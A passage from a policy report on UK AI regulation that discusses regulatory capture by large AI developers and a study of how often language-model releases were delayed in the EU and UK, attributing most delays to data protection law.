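Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Society for Computers & Law reports that a Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of this as a few companies competed to dominate the market for language models. Some people are suspicious of OpenAI's support for compulsory national rules for the same reason. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that a very rich company can more easily afford expensive independent testing.

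If testing one model cost £5 million, a company with £20 billion of revenue would spend 0.025 per cent of it on the tests, while a company with £20 million would spend a quarter. A law that made every AI company pay for such tests would therefore protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Thresholds such as California's $500 million of revenue largely avoid this problem, and OpenAI has itself argued that the rules should concentrate on the biggest companies. The drawback is that a small company could also train or adapt a dangerous model.

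The other way a regulator can be captured is by depending on the companies for knowledge. If only four or five companies understand the technology, the regulator will hear mainly their view of which safeguards are practical, and its staff may hope to work for them. The current British system already has this weakness, because AISI needs the developers' permission to test their models and so has more reason to avoid offending them than a regulator with a legal right of access would.

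### The cost to innovation

In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer said that the UK feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe, where regulation had damaged innovation. The peer denied that regulation and growth were opposed, and said that ministers were legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do anything comparable for AI safety.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Ritchie and colleagues worked on their proposal, has tried to measure one possible drawback, delayed releases. Its study *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which Smith cited in her criticism of the cyber bill, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared the dates on which each reached the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely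 reason for any delay.

Over eight years, companies delayed or withheld roughly 41 releases in the EU (11 per cent) and 26 in the UK (7 per cent), a difference of about 15. Most of these models were not the best available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's website, although European software developers could build on it from the start.

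The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The main cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, and products that handled images, sound or video had more trouble than text products. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

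The wording of the law cannot explain much of the difference between 11 and 7 per cent, because the EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection rules. The researchers think that EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. Black's account of interpretive risk would predict this, because a company that cannot tell how a regulator will read a principle may wait. Prompt guidance can shorten the wait without weakening the principle. Delays have also become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

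The study has not been through formal peer review. Its explanations for companies' decisions are inferred from public information, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when its product is not ready. Meta had by far the highest rate, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK, so its choices had a large effect on the totals. The figures omit models that nobody built, the money spent on compliance, and the effect on smaller companies, and they do not show whether any delay prevented harm.

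A British law that let a regulator hold back a model's release could cause longer delays than data protection has, particularly if the regulator had too few staff to examine the evidence promptly. But Britain can lose access to models without passing any such law. According to the study, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model as well as the restricted version of Mythos. The study suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.
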